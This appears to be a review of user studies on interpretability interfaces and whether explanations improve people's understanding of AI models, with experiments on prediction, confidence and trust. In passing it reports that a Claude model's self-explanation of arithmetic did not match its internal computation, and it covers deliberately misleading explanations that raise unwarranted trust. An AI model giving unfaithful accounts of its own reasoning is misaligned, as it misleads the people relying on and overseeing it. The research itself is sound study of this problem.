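# User Studies of Interpretability Interfaces and People's Understanding of Models

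## What the studies test and how they define understanding

AI models store the behaviour they learn from data as billions of numbers that even their developers cannot read directly. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers do. An interpretability interface is a screen or tool that shows people some of the findings. It may highlight the words that pushed a model towards its answer, or chart how strongly a trait such as flattery is active inside a chatbot. Engineers use these tools to look for faults, and some designers now build them for the public. In the December 2024 talk *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas argued that interpretability can make AI safer and more effective only if lay users have access to it as well as experts.

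Experiments can test whether people who use an interface end up with more accurate beliefs about the model. The results depend a good deal on what the display showed and what the researchers counted as understanding.

### What an interface can show

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. For a spam filter, it might highlight the words "claim your prize" in red. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 different techniques for it.

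Neuron and feature descriptions concern the inside of the model. A neuron is a single unit, and a feature is a pattern across many units. Researchers extract features because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. To describe a feature, a person or another model briefly summarizes what the texts that activate it most have in common. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a feature labeled "known entities" in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature becomes active at the name of the basketball player Michael Jordan and switches off the model's default refusal to answer. The model declines to answer when given the unknown name Michael Batkin, but when the researchers forced the feature on, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

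A circuit graph shows the links between such features. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. Anthropic estimated that reading a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. It has since released a public version of the graph tool on the website Neuronpedia, where users can generate a graph for their own prompt and change the feature values.

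Trait scores compress the model's internal activity into one number per trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, computed them for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. To get a score for empathy, they had the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, some asking for compassion and some for detachment. They averaged the activations (the internal numbers that arise as the model processes text) for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, **b**. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the program takes the activations **a** at the last word or word-piece of those instructions and measures how far they point in that direction:

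*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

A high *s* predicts an empathetic chatbot, a negative one a cold chatbot.

The last kind of explanation is the self-explanation, the reasons a language model writes for its own answer. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. But Anthropic found that the model had used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit.

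### From the model to a person's belief

When someone uses an interpretability interface to learn about a model, their conclusion depends on four steps, any of which can fail. The model computes something, a method turns part of that computation into numbers or words, a display presents them, and the person draws a conclusion from the display.

Karny and colleagues tested their trait scores by having another model write instructions that called for a trait at five different levels, then checking how closely the score followed the level. They report the fit as R², which is 1 when the level accounts for all the variation in the score and 0 when it accounts for none. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, about 0.56 for sycophancy, and only 0.34 for hallucination, the habit of making things up. Because the check compares the score with what the instructions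 asked for, even a high R² does not show that the score matches how the chatbot behaves in conversation.

The interface draws the scores as wedges in a circular chart and shows a percentage when the user points at one. The percentage is a position on a scale whose top is the highest score the researchers could obtain. A user who sees 30% beside "empathetic" and concludes that three replies in ten will be empathetic has failed at comprehension, which means reading correctly what an interface shows. A user who reads the chart correctly could still be wrong about the chatbot. For example, they might see a short wedge for "hallucinatory" and conclude that the chatbot will seldom invent facts, when the score is only loosely related to the trait.

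The second problem is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished it from plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested feature attributions for images by scrambling the models' learned values, or training models on random labels, and checking whether the highlighting changed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed; the others produced much the same picture whether or not the model had learned anything. Researchers cannot observe a language model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests whose results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing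 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how a readable but misleading display affects people's trust in a model. They built a set of rules for deciding which defendants were too risky for bail, using race and gender, the two features that law students most wanted left out. The researchers then wrote a substitute "explanation" that mentioned neither, relied on past jail terms and missed court dates, and matched 98.2% of the original's decisions. Such a match is possible when features are correlated. If two features always have the same value, a model that uses one and an explanation that names the other will agree on every case. Only 9.1% of the students who saw the real rules would have trusted the model enough to deploy it, compared with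 88% of those who saw the substitute, despite a warning that the explanation showed correlations and not causes. The study had 41 participants across four conditions, so each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the gap is large enough that the finding still holds.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who rated a language model's reasoning trace as helpful tended to accept its answer, and that the more convincing such explanations were, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers.

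### Six senses of understanding

Studies of interpretability interfaces use "understanding" to mean at least six different things. Each meaning has a different reference answer, which is the value a study compares with a participant's belief to score it as right or wrong.

| Sense | A typical question | Where the reference answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one understands | How far do you agree that you understood the explanation? | There is none |
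| Reading the display | Which trait has the longest wedge? | The display |
| Predicting outputs (simulatability) | Which species will the model name for this photograph? | The model's output |
| Answering counterfactual questions | Would the answer change without this word? | The model's output after the change |
| Finding faults | Why did the model get this case wrong? | A fault the researchers planted or confirmed |
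| Describing the mechanism | By what steps did the model get from Dallas to Austin? | Experiments on the model's internals |

The feeling of understanding is the easiest kind of understanding to measure. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, found that researchers evaluated understanding more than any other goal, often with questionnaires that used five- or seven-point scales. Some studies measure both how well people feel they understand and how well they can apply that understanding. *I-CEE* (2023) asked people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I understood the explanations" and also had them predict which bird species an image classifier would name. The two measures can give different results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes work on the illusion of explanatory depth,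 the tendency of laypeople to overrate their grasp of complex systems. People rated their own understanding lower when researchers made them apply what they thought they had understood.

Predicting a model's output correctly does not prove that a person understands the model either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can replicate a process without understanding what lies beneath it. Someone who wrongly believes that Claude carries the 1 will still correctly predict that it answers 95. A law student with the misleading bail rules could have predicted nearly every decision without knowing that race played a part. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer correctly from a false account, provided they change the right factor. If the question is what happens when a defendant's race changes and everything else stays the same, the misleading rules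 give the wrong answer.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, draw a related line between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, each of which can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the lyrics of a counting song about bottles. A person with shallow knowledge can say that it prints the song, or change the starting number. Deeper knowledge lets the person explain why the loop stops, notice that the last verse will read "1 bottles", and repair it. (They call the first kind, knowing that, "comprehension", a wider use of the word than the one above.)

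Objective tests can also be poor measures of understanding. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw three image classifiers that gave identical answers on five images and differed only in their explanations, then picked the one they thought would be most accurate on new images. The researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate classifiers produced more reasonable explanations. A participant could therefore do well by picking the classifier with the most sensible highlighting, which requires some understanding of highlighting but little knowledge of the classifiers.

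### How the experiments work

To find out whether an interface helps, researchers need to know how people perform without it. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version, and those who do not get the interface form the control group. Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to see either the trait chart or a panel of trait definitions with no chart. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was better informed from the start, but it cannot show whether the chart's content mattered or only its presence. Distinguishing these requires a sham interface, which looks real but carries no true information about the model.

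In a within-subjects design, the same people do the task under both conditions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers, first without its self-explanations and then with them. Comparing each person's results across conditions reduces the effect of differences between people, so a small study can detect smaller effects, but practice in the first round may account for part of any gain in the second.

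Effect size is how large a difference is. The usual measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. If people with an interface average 70 points and people without it 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Effect size is separate from statistical significance. Researchers usually call a difference significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Small trials often miss real effects. With 40 people in each group, a simple comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the true *d* is about 0.6 or more.

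Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about 80 of them right. In the GPT-4 study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This suggests that confidence rose more than the gain in accuracy justified, but it is not a strict measure of calibration because the points on the scale do not correspond to percentages. The trials of chatbot trait displays use "calibration error" to mean something else, the distance between a person's trait ratings and the trait scores.

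### How often anyone asks the users

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the tool, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors. The comparison should include explanations written by humans. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. This costs less and allows larger samples. The third level involves no people and uses a formal property, such as the brevity of an explanation, as a proxy for its quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once tests with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated.

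Most papers on explainable AI don't test their methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with humans. Three people scored each of those papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all 18,254.

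The 0.7% is better read as a minimum. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be just 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a roughly similar share, 11%, using a different method. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25. The researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

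Studies that test a method on people don't always test understanding. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as testing on people, many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. Thirteen of the papers don't include the number of participants.

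## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output for an input they have not seen. Experiments test this understanding by having participants study a model's behaviour, with or without an explanation, and then predict its outputs. Explanations improved predictions on some tasks and made no measurable difference on others. In the largest set of experiments, people who could see exactly how a model worked were often worse at noticing its biggest mistakes.

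### Forward and counterfactual tests

In a forward test, participants predict the model's output on new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after part of the input changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave students both tests. One of their models classified film reviews as positive or negative. It rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and still did after a program replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. In the counterfactual test, students had to predict whether the edit would change the rating.

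Both tests compare a student's prediction with the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time, so a student who judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its outputs while knowing nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore picked inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

The simulatability gain is the improvement that explanations bring over a baseline without them. The simplest version is a subtraction:

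gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide instead:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output on a new input x. The guess ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) comes from a person who studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) from a person who studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In one of their tasks, people who had studied 15 examples with highlighting predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs, while people who had studied them without highlighting predicted 62.9%. The ratio is 1.34 and the gain is 21 percentage points. The two measures can rank results differently. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a higher ratio than a rise from 80% to 90%, although both are gains of ten points.

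### When the explanation gives away the answer

Some explanations reveal the output that participants have to predict, a problem called leakage. LIME, a common feature attribution method, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the real one around a single input. Hase and Bansal's version listed the weights of five features along with the output they implied. Participants who saw this for the input they were being tested on could copy the answer. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a heatmap that encodes only the classifier's output. People could use it to predict every output without learning anything about how the classifier works.

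Researchers prevent leakage in a forward test by explaining only the examples that participants study and hiding the explanations during the test. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same items for both studying and testing. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation only for the original input, whose output they already knew. Half of the changed inputs kept that output and half did not, so a participant who always predicted the original output would have scored 50%.

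Hiding the explanations during the test makes it harder because participants must rely on memory, which has little to do with the model. In Hase and Bansal's study, students studied 16 examples and could not look back at them, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let participants consult the training examples during the test, so they had less to remember.

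The two studies also use different baselines. Hase and Bansal tested each student on the same items before and after adding explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations alone. Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each condition, so practice could not account for any gain.

Colin and colleagues also included a sham interface, which showed one group maps that marked the visually striking parts of each image without using the model. If highlighting helped only because it made people look harder at the pictures, this group should have improved too.

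### Which explanations helped, and on what data

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides the film reviews, the students worked with a model that predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's feature weights
- Anchor, a short rule that says when the model will almost always give the same output
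- Prototype, which shows the most similar case that the model has learned
- Decision Boundary, a series of small edits that ends in a different output
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points from an average baseline of 70.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about nine points either way. On film reviews, LIME added only one point, and no other method produced a clear gain either. Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points on counterfactual tests across both kinds of data, but did not help on forward tests. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may work only when people see them beside the input.

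These two results are weaker than they look. The study made twenty comparisons on overlapping data, so chance could easily have produced one significant result. Its confidence intervals were also wide, so it could have missed real gains from the other methods.

One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive. The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and also replaced two other words, so the rule no longer applied. The output flipped to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses were correct after the students saw explanations.

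The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were not a useful guide to which explanations worked.

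Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test six feature attribution methods for images. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the model's output on seven new ones. The first of three tasks used a classifier that the researchers had trained to tell huskies from wolves on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard image classifier, ResNet50, often confused. The table gives the utility of each method over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

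| Highlighting method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Sham map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The sham maps brought almost no benefit on any task, so the gains from real highlighting are unlikely to have come from closer attention alone. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is only modest, since the sham group did slightly better than the baseline on the leaves task.

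Highlighting is close to ideal for the husky classifier, because a person who sees that the snow is highlighted and the animal is not knows the rule. The foxes are harder because highlighting shows which parts of the image the model used, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted in both species, a participant still does not know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that highlighting helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but the correlation is based on only three tasks.

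They also checked whether more faithful methods were more useful. They measured faithfulness by how far the model's score fell when they removed the pixels a method had marked as important. Methods that did well on this measure did not help people more, and there were signs that they helped less. A faithful explanation can still be too complicated for people to use, or leave out what they need to predict the model's output.

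### Predicting when a model is sure or wrong

In some experiments, participants predict how confident a model will be, or whether it will be right. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, tested explanations of a model's confidence on 180 people, half with a model that predicted income and half with one that predicted whether employees would leave a company. Both were logistic regressions, simple models that add up weighted features to get a probability. The model's confidence was the difference between the probabilities of its two possible answers.

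The explanations showed how the model's confidence would change if a detail about the person were different. For example, the model was 57.8% confident that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000. If he had been a manager, its confidence would have been 30.1%. One group saw these alternatives in a table, another saw them as a graph, and a control group saw no explanation. All three groups then answered ten questions, predicting which of three people the model would be most confident about.

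Both kinds of explanation improved people's scores on both datasets. In every comparison with the control group, the effect size *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.41, which is usually considered medium to large. Scores did not differ significantly between the table and the graph.

This is one of the clearest positive results, but the test was lenient because participants could see the explanations while they answered, and the questions often matched the explanations closely. One question described three 25-year-olds who differed only in occupation, and their occupations were the same three as in the example above. Participants could read the order of the occupations from the explanation and apply it to the new people. This works for a logistic regression because an occupation shifts the total by the same amount for everyone. It could fail for a more complex model, where the effect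 of an occupation might depend on age or education.

The control group saw only the three people and the model's prediction, with no information about confidence. Participants lost two points for a wrong answer and earned one for a right answer, so it was often sensible to answer that there was not enough information. The gain therefore shows that people can use these explanations, but it is weaker evidence of how well they understood the model.

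Participants' written answers revealed two kinds of mistake. In the employment data, the table labelled some categories, such as job levels, with numbers. Many participants wrongly assumed that the model's confidence rose steadily with the number. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong answers about categories in the table group. Others looked for the nearest example instead of the trend. One participant saw that the model was most confident an employee would leave at a daily pay rate of 400. When asked to choose between rates of 200, 201 and 247, they picked 247 because it was closest to 400, although the model's confidence rose as pay fell.

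Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, had 90 people predict whether a system would answer a question about a photograph correctly. Explanations improved their predictions, but the improvement was significant only for questions the system got wrong. A map of the parts of the photograph the system attends to can make an error easy to foresee, for instance when the question is about a man and the map marks a tree. In an earlier experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), described in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting did not help people predict such a system's answers.

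Alipour and colleagues' explanations also included outlines and descriptions that people had previously made for the photographs, and these may have provided some of the help. Unlike Hase and Bansal, they found that participants predicted better after rating an explanation as more helpful. The results may differ because Hase and Bansal asked whether an explanation revealed the model's reasons, while Alipour and colleagues asked whether it helped with the prediction.

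### When people can see the whole model

In most of these experiments, a participant might fail to predict the model's output because the explanation misdescribed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) removed that possibility in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by showing some participants the model itself. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and pre-registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

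The models estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Each was a linear regression, which multiplies every feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw a "clear" version with the weights on the screen, and others saw a "black box" that showed only the features and the price. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment, even when the model used two.

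The researchers built the models so that both predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for nearly every apartment in the experiment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked rather than what it predicted.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten example apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The table shows the average results for the first ten test apartments, in thousands of dollars. The average apartment sold for about $1.2 million.

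| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Error in estimating the real price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

As the researchers expected, people who saw the clear model with two features were best at predicting its output. The test statistic implies that they differed from the other three groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. A clear model was not enough by itself, since people who saw all eight weights made the worst guesses.

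Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. How closely people followed the model mattered because those with a model were more accurate than those without one, but would have been even more accurate if they had accepted its prices.

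The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a serious mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment, so the researchers chose apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models priced it far too high, and people who saw a clear model stayed closer to that price than people who saw a black box. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a clear model made larger errors in estimating its sale price than people with a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

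Transparency did have an effect, but a smaller one than it had on prediction. For the three-bathroom apartment, the published statistics imply a Cohen's *d* of about 0.2 in the first experiment. The second experiment repeated the test on 750 new people, with prices cut to typical American levels, and *d* was about 0.3.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is information overload, in which the weights take up visual attention rather than memory, and people overlook the odd combination of features. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could predict the two-feature model well would have guessed its inflated price, and that guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. Black-box participants often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses of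 its price were lower.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

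Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the revised one and *m* the model's predicted price. A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its price. Again, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the black box with eight features. But this time those who saw a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes. They had already looked at each apartment without any weights to distract them, and they had their own first estimate in front of them.

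The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was designed to separate overload from anchoring. Participants no longer guessed the model's price, and half saw a message that an unusual apartment might be an outlier. Without the message, people with a clear model valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people with a black box (*d* about 0.4). With the message, both groups valued it at $1.27 million on average.

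Anchoring on one's own guess cannot explain the gap in the fourth experiment, because nobody made such a guess. Overload is a better explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The message directed attention to the layout, but it also gave everyone a reason to doubt the price, which could have closed the gap whatever its cause. The researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. They acknowledge that a participant who corrected a price may not have known why the model was wrong.

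The experiments also used only laypeople, one kind of simple model and one subject area. People who work with models every day might handle the weights better. Even so, the main finding appeared in three of the four experiments. The researchers suggested testing some inexpensive changes to the interface, such as warning people about unusual inputs, asking for their own judgement first, or hiding the model's internals until someone asks to see them.

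### From small models to language models

Most of these models do one narrow task and choose from a few possible outputs. A language model can write almost anything, and its self-explanation often states the answer, so leakage is hard to avoid in a forward test. A counterfactual test is a better fit because participants read the model's explanation of one answer and then predict its answer to a related question. Self-explanations may improve these predictions only slightly. In the 2026 study of GPT-4 described earlier, they raised people's accuracy by two percentage points.

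Neither test would reveal the mistake of the person in the earlier example who believes that Claude adds by carrying the 1, but a question about the model's internals could. If researchers disabled the path that estimates the rough size of the sum, the last digit might still be right while the rest of the answer was wrong. A person who believes that Claude carries the 1 would have no reason to predict that result.

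## Experiments that compare confidence with accuracy

Explanations can make people much more confident in their predictions without making the predictions much more accurate. In the 2026 study of GPT-4 described earlier, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, reading the model's self-explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, to 63.4%. Other researchers have found a similar mismatch with feature attributions, with explanations that contain almost no information, and with longer answers from language models. In one experiment, however, extra information left people slightly less confident and more accurate.

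### Surer but hardly better

The 28 participants in the GPT-4 study were student volunteers. Most used language models often, but only two said they knew explainable AI in depth. Each participant read a yes-or-no question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4, a model from 2023) and a follow-up question. They then rated their confidence and guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up.

One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In the second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's reasons for its first answer, for instance that an Oscar is an award and that throwing balls at it would damage it. These reasons do not determine how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up.

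The researchers made the follow-up questions in seven ways and tested 100 of each type. The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly.

| Type of follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| "If" clause that reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
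| Extra facts added to the question | 76% | 82% |
| Synonym or broader term for a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |

People did worse than the 50% expected by chance on the reversed assumptions, even when they were shown an explanation. The paper reports confidence only as an overall average, so readers can't tell whether people were less sure about these questions.

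Participants also wrote a sentence or two about each guess. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up. At other times, a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

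The overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be due to chance. Practice could also explain it, since the second phase seems to have repeated the same questions and no control group answered them twice without explanations.

Familiarity and the instructions may also have raised confidence. The first-phase instructions included a sample comment for people who were unsure, but the second-phase samples all drew a definite conclusion from the explanation. One line described the explanation as the robot's reasoning about the follow-up question, although GPT-4 had written it about the original one. Anyone who took that line literally would have thought they were reading the robot's answer to the follow-up question. The study is therefore weak evidence that the explanations themselves caused the whole rise in confidence, but accuracy did not rise as much.

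The researchers also had language models make the same predictions, and the explanations improved the models' accuracy much more than people's. But the models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as an error. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 guessed 77% of the time without explanations and 92% with them. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%. Its gain might have been much smaller if it had had to answer every question, as people did. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human participants.

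### How to score confidence

The simplest measure of excess confidence is the overconfidence gap:

overconfidence gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

If someone is 90% sure on average and right 62% of the time, the gap is 28 percentage points. A negative gap means the person is underconfident.

The formula requires confidence in percentages, which the GPT-4 study did not collect. As a rough illustration, suppose 1 on its scale meant 50% (a guess between yes and no), 5 meant 100%, and the steps between were equal. Average confidence would then have risen from 78% to 92%, and the gap from 16 to 29 points. Participants may have used the scale quite differently.

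The gap can also hide errors that cancel out. Someone who is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time, and 50% sure of an equal number that are right 90% of the time, has a gap of zero. The Brier score avoids this by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

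Suppose Ana says she is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Each right answer scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one scores 0.6² = 0.36, so her average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Ben says 90% every time and is right 62% of the time. His right answers score 0.01 and his wrong ones score 0.81, so his average is 0.62 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.81 ≈ 0.31. Lower scores are better, so Ben does worse than Ana even though he is right more often. He would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25 regardless of accuracy.

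When a person gives the same confidence *c* for every answer and is right with frequency *a*, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is the square of the overconfidence gap, which is 0.078 for Ben. His extra two points of accuracy make his second part only 0.004 lower than Ana's. An interface that moved someone from Ana's results to Ben's would make their beliefs about the model worse, even though a test of accuracy alone would show a small improvement.

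### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth is not specific to AI. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) first showed it with everyday devices and natural phenomena. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

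*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that one cause of overconfidence is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Another proposed cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Feature attribution may encourage this second mistake because it names and scores the parts of the input but does not show how the model combines them.

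Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used such an interface. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered the risk.

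The shading came from SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. The average predicted risk was 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. The same detail could have a different effect for another borrower, because features interact in a random forest. Someone who learned that "more dependants means less risk" might therefore feel they understood the model but still predict its outputs badly.

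Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and another 107 worked online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of individual values and how those values might interact.

| When people rated their understanding | With moderator | Online |
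|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

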